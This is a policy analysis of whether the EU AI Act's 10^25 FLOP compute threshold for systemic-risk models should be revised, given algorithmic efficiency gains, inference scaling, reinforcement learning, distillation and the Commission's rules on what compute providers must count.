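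"Algorithmic progress in language models" estimates, using its preferred statistical model, that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the main training run. Even at that pace, growth in compute contributed more to progress than better algorithms did.

### One set of facts, two thresholds

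At a halving time of eight months, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 2^(36/8), or about 22.6, in three years. A capability that took 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2023 would take about 4.4 × 10^23 at the end of 2026. Halving times of five and 14 months, the ends of the interval, would give 6.8 × 10^22 and 1.7 × 10^24. Over the same three years, frontier training runs that grow four- to five-fold a year become 64 to 125 times larger.

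| From the end of 2023 to the end of 2026 | Calculation | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for what took 10^25 in 2023 | 10^25 ÷ 22.6 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| What 10^25 buys now, in 2023 terms | 10^25 × 22.6 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Threshold that costs as much to reach as in 2023 | 10^25 × 3.4 | 3.4 × 10^25 |
| Threshold as far below the largest run as in 2023 | 10^25 × 64 to 125 | 6.4 × 10^26 to 1.25 × 10^27 |

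A model trained with 10^25 FLOP today is therefore much stronger than one trained with the same compute in 2023, but it is also much further behind the leading models, which use similar methods and far more compute. A regulator who wants to hold capability fixed would lower the threshold to about 4.4 × 10^23 FLOP, while one who wants to follow the frontier would raise it to at least 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Both regulators can accept the same facts and still choose thresholds that differ by a factor of about 1,400 to 2,800, because their goals differ.

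*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that the threshold must be lowered if developers can train catastrophically dangerous models below it. It adds that the threshold cannot be lowered indefinitely, because governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train such a model.

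Better algorithms won't necessarily bring the leading models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues find that companies have so far tended to use efficiency gains to do larger training runs. That trend may be weakening. The largest run Epoch AI knows of, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, used 25 times GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25, well short of 64 times. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page also lists a September 2025 analysis of why GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. A threshold that kept its 2023 distance from the largest known run would be 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

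### Faster estimates since 2025

Most later studies of published models have found faster progress than Ho and colleagues did in 2024, but with very wide margins. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

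C = k × ln(F) + b

The compute needed for a given capability falls each year by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The parameter k measures how much extra compute helps, b rises as methods improve, and Δb is the annual rise in b. With Δb estimated at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the factor is e^1.77, or about six.

The weak point is k, which Ho and colleagues estimated from three families of Meta's Llama models because each family used one training recipe at several sizes. They estimated a fourfold annual reduction from Llama 2 alone and a twentyfold one from Llama 3.1 alone, and could not explain the difference. Their full range runs from no progress to a fiftyfold reduction a year.

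Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, drew a line through the most efficient models of 2023 to 2025 at each of several scores on a widely used index. The median line implied that the compute needed to reach a given score fell 16-fold a year, and a subjectively weighted average implied about 60-fold. The rates from individual lines ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, so the method is fragile. Scher's overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 200.

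Scher measured how quickly developers catch up with a level of capability that someone else has already reached. This can be faster than progress at the frontier, since followers know the goal is achievable and can train on data from stronger models. A critic commenting on the post added that newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models use more computation when they answer. For the AI Act, the rate of catching up matters most if the threshold is meant to track a fixed level of capability. If it is meant to follow the frontier, regulators need to know whether the leading developers themselves can make do with less compute.

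In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold over about a year and a half. The smallest training run that a major developer needed to score 15 per cent on the MMLU-Pro benchmark, a low score, shrank 50-fold. At the frontier, however, they attributed 80 to 90 per cent of performance to compute.

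That last share may be too high. Mertens and colleagues estimate that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-4.5 would therefore have taken about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times as much as the largest training run Epoch knows of.

Their results also undermine the 2024 estimate's assumption that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. Some major developers used compute up to 61 times as efficiently as small ones, and efficiency could differ 40-fold between models from the same company. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 studies, acknowledged in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) that this assumption was "clearly false" and might have severely distorted the result. Ho's best guess, including later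 training stages, was that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a more cautious estimate of two- to sixfold a year.

### Whether the gains depend on scale

Experiments have produced much lower figures. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations individually saved less than half the compute, and together they produced a gain of less than tenfold. The 2024 estimate implied a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, so the experiments left nearly all of it unexplained.

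They found that much of the remainder came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. They extrapolated that it reached 352-fold at the 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP typical of notable models in 2023. At that scale, a better balance between model size and training data added 3.7-fold, and everything else added 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year.

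If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the historical rate of efficiency gains is a poor guide to progress since the AI Act's negotiators chose the threshold. GPT-4 was already a Transformer, so no developer could match it with less compute after 2023 by switching from LSTMs to Transformers. Any compute savings since then must have come from other sources, such as better data, newer designs and later stages of training. Small developers may also have gained less from past innovations than large ones, which weakens the case for lowering the threshold to cover small training runs.

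However, this is a long extrapolation from experiments that used less than about 10^18 FLOP, and Gundlach and colleagues did not test better data or post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also suggests that developers may have found methods that suit large scale because they were scaling up. If compute became scarce, they might look for different methods.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with published methods and public datasets from successive years between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10^19 FLOP. Better data gave a 12-fold gain, and better model designs gave a 3.7-fold gain. The newest combination improved on the oldest by 1.57-fold a year. They warn that some innovations help only at larger scales, and that careful data selection may matter less for large models. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*,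 Gundlach found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size held constant.

The table applies each central estimate to the three years since the end of 2023.

| Estimate | Basis | Annual reduction | What 10^25 FLOP would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small training experiments | 1.57-fold | 2.6 × 10^24 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1-fold | 1.1 × 10^24 |
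| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model of text prediction | 2.8-fold | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6-fold | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | Judgement from the literature | 10-fold | 10^22 |
| Scher, median | Most efficient models at each score | 16-fold | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| Scher, weighted average | Most efficient models at each score | 60-fold | 4.6 × 10^19 |

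The last figure is less than five times the compute of Patel and Han's largest experiment, which produced nothing close to GPT-4, so a 60-fold annual rate almost certainly cannot have lasted three years. Over the same period, even a sixfold annual rate would put the compute needed for 2023's leading capabilities below 10^23 FLOP, where the Act's two tiers would merge. A regulator who accepted the sixfold rate and wanted to hold capability fixed would need a different measure.

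### DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Based on the model's size and training data, its training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the threshold. The hardware figures are consistent with that total. According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), training took 2.788 million Nvidia H800 chip-hours and cost about $5.5 million. To reach the total in that time, each chip would have averaged about 3.3 × 10^14 operations per second, roughly a third of its maximum at 16-bit precision, which is a normal rate for a large run.

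The best comparison is with Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta also published its training figures. Llama used about 11.5 times as much compute and came out five months earlier. In DeepSeek's own tests (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), V3's base model beat Llama's on most benchmarks, especially in mathematics and programming. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, places V3 level with OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose developers have not disclosed how much compute they used for training.

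Part of the 11.5-fold difference in compute between Llama and V3 reflects Meta's design choices rather than five months of algorithmic progress. Llama used all its parameters for every token, a compute-intensive design that other developers were already abandoning. GPT-4 is a fairer starting point. It came out in March 2023, 21 months before V3. If the compute needed to match it had halved every eight months, its 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have shrunk to about 3.2 × 10^24 by V3's release. DeepSeek used almost exactly that amount to train a better model. V3 equals GPT-4o, which scores 1.77 on Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, compared with 1.60 for the original GPT-4. For this one developer, progress was therefore somewhat faster than the historical rate.

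DeepSeek stayed below the threshold while its models improved. According to the discussion of Scher's post, Epoch estimates that V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025, took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. It scored 65.9 on the index Scher used, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, scored 49.9. For 2026, Anthropic's disclosure that most of its Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP shows that leading developers can save compute too, but this upper limit does not establish that any of those models fell below 10^25.

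### Prices per benchmark score

The price of getting a given benchmark score from a model has also fallen fast. This doesn't show that training compute has fallen equally fast, though people sometimes cite it as evidence, because a company can cut its prices without any change in the compute used for training. Its chips may be cheaper, competitors may be forcing it to accept lower profits, or it may have found a more efficient way to run a model it trained long ago.

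Developers can make a model cheaper to use without reducing its training compute. Suppose one model has 400 billion parameters and trains on 4 trillion tokens, while another has 100 billion and trains on 16 trillion. Both take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by the usual scaling laws they would perform about equally well. But the smaller model needs only a quarter as much computation for each token it produces, so its developer could charge perhaps a quarter of the price. Anyone who inferred training compute from prices would wrongly conclude that training had become four times as efficient.

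Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses prices to estimate how much computation a model needs to answer questions, a purpose they suit. Adjusted for better hardware, the prices of openly available models imply that the computation needed for a fixed score on the GPQA Diamond benchmark fell about 3.2-fold a year. Tadepalli then pools this figure with three training estimates to get about 2.5-fold a year.

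*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* warns against reading such figures as confirmation of the 2024 training estimate. It compares three published estimates with halving times of between six and eight months and argues that their agreement is a coincidence, because two concern training and the third concerns the use of finished models. The Commission should rely only on training estimates in an explanatory note for a delegated act.

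### When a revision becomes necessary

Estimates of algorithmic progress are too uncertain to show that a new threshold is "necessary" or what it should be. Anson Ho's interval of 2- to 50-fold a year implies that the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of 8 to 125,000 over three years. Officials would do better to look at the models that developers have trained.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a way to adjust a compute threshold for algorithmic efficiency, as part of a plan for pausing dangerous AI development. Regulators would run a broad set of capability tests and adjust the threshold when a model reached a given score with less compute than the previous record. They would also need a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. The plan uses a fixed level of capability, but the AI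 Office could adapt it to the Act's definition by using the best current models as the standard. Every six months, the Office would record the smallest training run that produced a model about as good as those.

If that record stayed above 10^25 FLOP, the threshold would not need lowering. The Commission could designate one or two exceptions individually. If four or five unrelated developers got below 10^25 FLOP within a year, however, the case for lowering the threshold would be strong. The Office would have to confirm each compute figure, count the compute used to generate synthetic data, and let every model use the same amount of computation when answering the tests.

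If the Office tests models just above 10^25 FLOP to see whether the threshold should rise, it should choose recent ones. A 2024 model may be far behind the leaders mainly because its methods are old. If the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months, a developer could match that model two years later with an eighth of the compute. If recent models were also far behind, the Commission could say that 10^25 FLOP no longer identified the most advanced models, even with current methods.

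The AI Office can get better data than outside researchers because most providers must tell it, on request, how much compute they used for training. It could therefore check forecasts of efficiency gains. For example, a forecast in the discussion of Scher's post was that someone would match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by 29 September 2026, a 13-fold reduction in a year.

Erben and colleagues also ask whether enforcement authorities could fund their own experiments, in which researchers remove one innovation at a time and measure the effect. They call such work prohibitively expensive at the frontier, but smaller runs would still be useful. If a run of 10^25 FLOP costs tens of millions of euros, one of 10^22 costs tens of thousands. A few dozen runs of that size would cost a few million euros at most, and each would be a thousand times larger than Patel and Han's biggest.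 These runs would show whether the gains keep growing with scale, which is the main reason the experiments and the studies of published models disagree.

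## Capability gained through inference, reinforcement learning and distillation

A model's training FLOP can understate its capability if the model reasons for longer when it answers, undergoes reinforcement learning after pre-training, or learns from a stronger model's outputs (distillation). Each of these can raise a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP to the level of one trained with more. They pose different problems for the Commission, because a developer can add up the compute it uses for reinforcement learning before release, whereas the compute used to produce answers depends on what users do later.

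### Longer reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each token it generates takes about 2 FLOP per parameter in use. If a model uses 100 billion parameters per token, a 500-token reply takes about 10^14 FLOP and 50,000 tokens of reasoning take about 10^16. Generating 100 attempts of that length and keeping the best answer takes about 10^18. The model's training compute is the same in all three cases.

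Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, draws on research from 2021 and 2023 in which ten times more inference-time compute often helped as much as 3 to 10 times more pre-training. This gives a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude (factors of ten):

effective orders = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform like one trained with 10^(24 + 0.7 × 4) FLOP, or about 6 × 10^26 FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10^27.

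The rule is rough, and it predates most of today's reasoning models. Longer reasoning helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. Many methods stop helping beyond a certain point, although OpenAI showed its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as the smaller o1-mini.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that plays the board game Go, provides an unusually clean measurement of the gain from search at inference. Its final network was rated 3,055 when it chose moves without searching ahead, about the level of a human professional, and 5,185 with search, far above any human player. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the size of this gain is weak evidence about language models.

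### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the first model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This happens before release and counts as training. Training FLOP understates the resulting capability because reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly while adding little to the total.

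The share of compute that developers use for post-training has grown. Erben and colleagues estimate that Meta used about 1 per cent as much compute to fine-tune Llama 3.1 405B as to pre-train it. DeepSeek used roughly 20 per cent of the training compute for its reasoning model, R1, on post-training. Since R1 started from V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, its total would be about 4.1 × 10^24, less than half the threshold. Erben and colleagues consider the improvement in reasoning disproportionately large for the compute used, but warn that this is a single case.

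*Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the information company Thomson Reuters further trained Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, mainly for legal, tax and journalistic work. The team used 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about 2.5 × 10^23 for continued training on text and 2.0 × 10^23 for reinforcement learning. The final run cost less than $450,000 in chip time, although the whole project cost about $40 million.

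| Test | Qwen3.5-397B | Thomson | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 73.0 | 78.5 | 79.5 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 70.6 | 85.7 | 86.9 |
| Tax questions | 85.1 | 87.9 | 86.9 |
| Mathematics | 94.9 | 94.0 | 98.7 |
| Coding | 43.9 | 39.9 | 57.4 |

Further training raised the model's overall average almost to that of one of Anthropic's strongest models of the time. But legal work counts heavily in that average, and Thomson Reuters wrote many of the tests. The model got slightly worse at coding, which matters more for cyberattacks. These results are good evidence that a modest amount of further training can bring a model close to the frontier in chosen fields, but weak evidence that it can do so in every field.

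The usual formula, 6 × N × D, can also omit much of the computation in reinforcement learning, because it counts only the tokens on which the developer trains the model. In AlphaGo Zero's training, searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, while training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training step would have missed more than 99 per cent of the total.

### Distillation

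In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so the student avoids much of the work that gave the teacher its abilities. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that distillation and similar ways of reusing models can reduce the compute needed by up to about tenfold. They caution that the experiments behind such estimates were not designed to measure this saving, and that several used small models from before 2024.

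Fine-tuning on synthetic data, which is generated by a model, can have similar effects. In one 2023 experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45 to 68 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems after extra training that used about 2 per cent as much compute as its original training. Small models improved this way still seem less flexible than larger ones when they face different kinds of problems.

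Chen and colleagues avoided large-scale distillation partly because a student model typically cannot surpass its teacher. If that is right, distillation spreads existing capabilities and seldom creates new ones. But developers can also let a model reason at length, use distillation to train a new version to produce the same answers without the long reasoning, and repeat the process. DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero this way. Ord thought the same cycle might greatly improve language models but might equally stall after a few rounds.

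### What inference scaling changes for governance

Ord argues that the consequences depend on where developers use the extra inference compute. If they use it to answer users, capable models become expensive to run. A company that needs 100 times as much compute per task can serve only 1 per cent as many tasks on the day of release, which gives society more time to react. Stolen or openly released models also become less dangerous, because whoever runs them has to pay for the reasoning. But regulators can then no longer use training compute to separate potentially dangerous models from the rest.

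If companies use inference during training, the compute still counts towards the threshold, but outsiders may know less about the best models. Ord worried that a company could improve a model substantially in private because the AI Act's oversight begins only at deployment. The European Commission has since narrowed that gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which count a model as on the EU market even if a company uses it only internally, provided the use is essential for a product or service it supplies to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU.

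Ord wrote when pre-training had reportedly stalled near the scale of GPT-4. Much larger training runs, such as Grok 4's, have since shown that developers were scaling up training and inference together.

### What providers must count

In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. This follows recital 111 and is broader than what Erben and colleagues proposed. They would have left out the compute for most synthetic data because developers can reuse the data for other models.

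| Computation | Counts towards 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and other updates to the model's parameters | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training models whose parameters the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Training a teacher model for distillation | No |
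| Training a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests, failed experiments and research that only teaches the staff something | No |

The guidelines have no separate rule for reinforcement learning, but the general rule and the one on synthetic data cover most of it. Suppose a model generates 100 answers of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so generation uses 200 units of compute and training uses 60. The provider must count all 260, whereas the 6 × N × D formula, applied to the ten chosen answers, would give only 60.

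Merged models can cross the threshold even if none of their components does. If a developer separately trains three models with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each and averages their parameters, the total is 1.2 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Merging rarely triples capability, so the compute total probably overstates what such a model can do. For cases where a developer instead assembles several trained models into one larger model, Erben and colleagues suggested counting only the largest component.

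Providers may use any estimation method that they believe is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith might therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25. This margin of error is larger than the amount of compute at stake in many of the disputes over what to include.

### A distilled model under the rules

Suppose one company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and another trains a student model with 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The teacher uses 400 billion parameters per token and generates 100 billion tokens. The second company discards half of these tokens and keeps the other half private. The student has 10 billion parameters and trains on 5 trillion tokens, including the 50 billion kept from the teacher.

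| Computation | FLOP | Counted for the student |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | 5 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Training the student: 6 × 10^10 × (5 × 10^12) | 3 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^23 |
| Generating the teacher's text: 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^11 | 8 × 10^22 | 8 × 10^22 |
| Total | | 3.8 × 10^23 |

The student's total is less than 4 per cent of the threshold, so the presumption does not apply. The total is above 10^23 FLOP, which normally makes a language model general-purpose, so its provider has the ordinary duties. Even if the teacher had written all 5 trillion tokens and the company had discarded none, the total would be 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The teacher would have to generate about 12 trillion tokens, more than twice as many as the student trained on, for the student to reach 10^25 FLOP.

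The second company might not be able to do this calculation exactly, because if it bought the teacher's answers through an API, it would probably have to guess how many parameters the teacher used.

The answer is less clear if one company trains both models. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training compute from the student's total. But it treats everything a provider develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, and mentions distillation among the techniques that make it hard to tell whether models are distinct. On that reading, the student could share the teacher's classification and duties. A student with a large pre-training run of its own is more plausibly a separate model. The Commission would help providers by saying which rule takes priority.

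### The one-third rule

The one-third cutoff for companies that modify someone else's model is a proxy for a broader test of whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the new provider must notify the Commission. For other general-purpose models, the cutoff is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if the company cannot estimate the original model's training compute.

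The Commission made the cutoff relative because training a large model on a given amount of new data takes more compute than training a small model on the same data. It acknowledged that few modifications would at first reach a third of the original model's training compute, but expected more to do so as companies spent more on them.

The rule's compute cutoff can miss large changes in ability from reinforcement learning. DeepSeek spent about 8 × 10^23 FLOP turning V3 into R1, roughly a quarter of V3's own training compute. Another company doing the same work would have stayed below the cutoff of 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, although few modifications have changed a model's abilities so much. The cutoff is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat that company as a provider, but the company would have little reason to expect this.

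Whether Thomson Reuters becomes a provider by releasing Thomson, a modified version of Qwen3.5-397B, can depend on the original model's training compute, which is unpublished. Qwen3.5-397B uses 17 billion parameters per token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as developers did with two of the small models in the guidelines' examples, the original run took about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. The cutoff would be a third of that, or 1.2 × 10^24. Thomson Reuters' 4.6 × 10^23 is below it, so the company would not normally become a provider. If it could not estimate the original compute, the cutoff would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 and it would become one.

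Chen and colleagues concluded that Thomson was below the systemic-risk threshold, but they counted only the 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP they used themselves. When a model is built on existing parameters, the compute used to train those parameters also counts. Their conclusion is almost certainly still right, because Alibaba would have had to train the original model on about 94 trillion tokens for the total to reach 10^25 FLOP.

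### Why inference compute makes a poor trigger

Providers can estimate training compute before training begins, but not inference compute, because users decide how long a model reasons and how many times it attempts a task. The model in the first example used 10,000 times as much compute on its hardest task as on a short reply. By Ord's rule of thumb, that is equivalent to about a 600-fold increase in training compute. The same model could therefore be far below a combined threshold on one task and far above it on another.

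Adding up all the compute a model uses after release would not solve the problem. If 100 million people each asked for one short reply, the total would be 10^22 FLOP, 10,000 times as much as the hard problem needed. Such a measure would mostly identify popular models, which a regulator could do more directly by counting users.

A provider could limit the reasoning time on its own service and report that limit. This would not work for open models, which other people run on their own hardware. Months after a model's release, somebody may also find a better way to use extra reasoning. Ord points out that the present rules regulate potentially dangerous objects, whereas an inference threshold would regulate dangerous uses of them.

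*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026), a paper on governing inference, accepts that training compute is still useful for a first selection of models and asks what regulators could do after release. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. For 15 of them, the basic technology is already in commercial use, but the rating assumes a cooperative company and users of limited skill. None of the 20 would be adequate against a state running the models itself, and fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than checking a training run does.

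The ratings are mostly one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. But the paper makes a good case for handling inference through continuing supervision. Providers of systemic-risk models already have to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, which should include the risks that appear when people let it reason for longer. Models outside the systemic-risk class that reach the frontier only with heavy inference are a harder problem.

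### Comparing the remedies

Revising the guidelines is the quickest remedy, since the Commission can do it without a delegated act and has said that its list of exclusions may change. The Commission could count the teacher's training compute, which would raise the student's total in the example to just over 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But any small model that learned from the same teacher would also cross the threshold, however little it learned. Counting only a fair share of the teacher's compute would be better in principle, but Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to calculate one. Much of the text on the internet also now comes from AI models, and a developer often cannot tell which model wrote it.

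Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators account for both model reuse and unusually heavy inference when they apply compute thresholds. They concede that this would be hard to enforce for inference, because regulators would have to monitor hundreds of smaller models. In the EU, the Commission also could not plausibly use guidelines to add the compute that users consume after deployment, because Article 51(2) concerns computation used for training and recital 111 refers to activities "prior to deployment".

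Wider counting rules also depend more on providers' honesty. In the earlier survey of hardware controls, Ansari noted that neither the EU nor the United States had an independent technical means of checking reported training compute or detecting attempts to evade the threshold through distillation or fine-tuning. A large pre-training run leaves traces in chip purchases and electricity use, but a few weeks of generating synthetic data look much like ordinary service to customers.

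Lowering the threshold would be simpler, but the reduction would have to be large. The threshold would have to be about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to cover R1. To cover the distilled student, it would have to be below 3.8 × 10^23, close to the level at which language models become general-purpose. Offsetting a 10,000-fold increase in inference by Ord's rule would require a threshold of about 1.6 × 10^22, which is below that level.

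Ord suggests a second, lower threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from long reasoning. In the EU this might mean 10^25 FLOP for most models and 10^24 for reasoning models, which would cover R1 but not the distilled student. A second compute figure would also fit the Commission's power to amend "thresholds" more closely than an inference measure would. But the distinction between reasoning models and others has become much less useful since 2025. All ten of the large models in Chen and colleagues' main comparison can reason at length, so the lower threshold would in practice apply to nearly every developer.

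Some proposals for international treaties set separate compute limits for different stages of training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify such treaties, compares eight proposals, one of which would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23. Thomson Reuters' reinforcement learning alone used twice that post-training limit. The proposal is meant to halt dangerous development, which requires much stricter limits than a law that only adds duties. For the AI Act, a separate post-training figure would be more useful as information that providers report than as a trigger for additional duties.

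Designation suits these cases best, because the Commission can judge what a model does without attributing its abilities to a particular stage of training. It could designate R1 or the distilled student if either matched the most advanced models. But the duties would begin only when the Commission informed the provider, and the AI Office would first have to notice the model. The Office should test the model with several amounts of reasoning to avoid misleading results like R1's low score in Hobbhahn and colleagues' demonstration.

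### Whether large training runs still come first

Defenders of the threshold can reply that these methods all build on large training runs. Distillation requires a teacher model, reinforcement learning works best on an already knowledgeable model, and longer reasoning eventually stops helping a weak model. If new capabilities appear first in models above the threshold, regulators can study them there before smaller developers catch up. Erben and colleagues similarly describe pre-training as a necessary foundation for what comes later.

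The evidence from 2026 supports part of this reply. Thomson Reuters started from a model that Chen and colleagues considered broadly comparable to the frontier of November 2025, and by their account advanced it by up to seven months' worth of progress on many tasks. The original training run probably took several times as much compute as everything Thomson Reuters added, but it was almost certainly below 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold would not have caught it.

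Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models is compatible with the reply as long as the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP. All of those models may have exceeded that threshold. Grok 4, released in 2025, still had the largest training run that Epoch AI knows of. Models have improved a great deal since then, probably in large part through better methods and more post-training.

The reply is also weaker for capabilities that some model already has. The first model to show a capability provides a useful warning only if regulators can act before others reproduce it. Thomson Reuters went from its first experiments with Qwen3.5-397B to a finished model in three months. A delegated act's objection period alone lasts at least that long.
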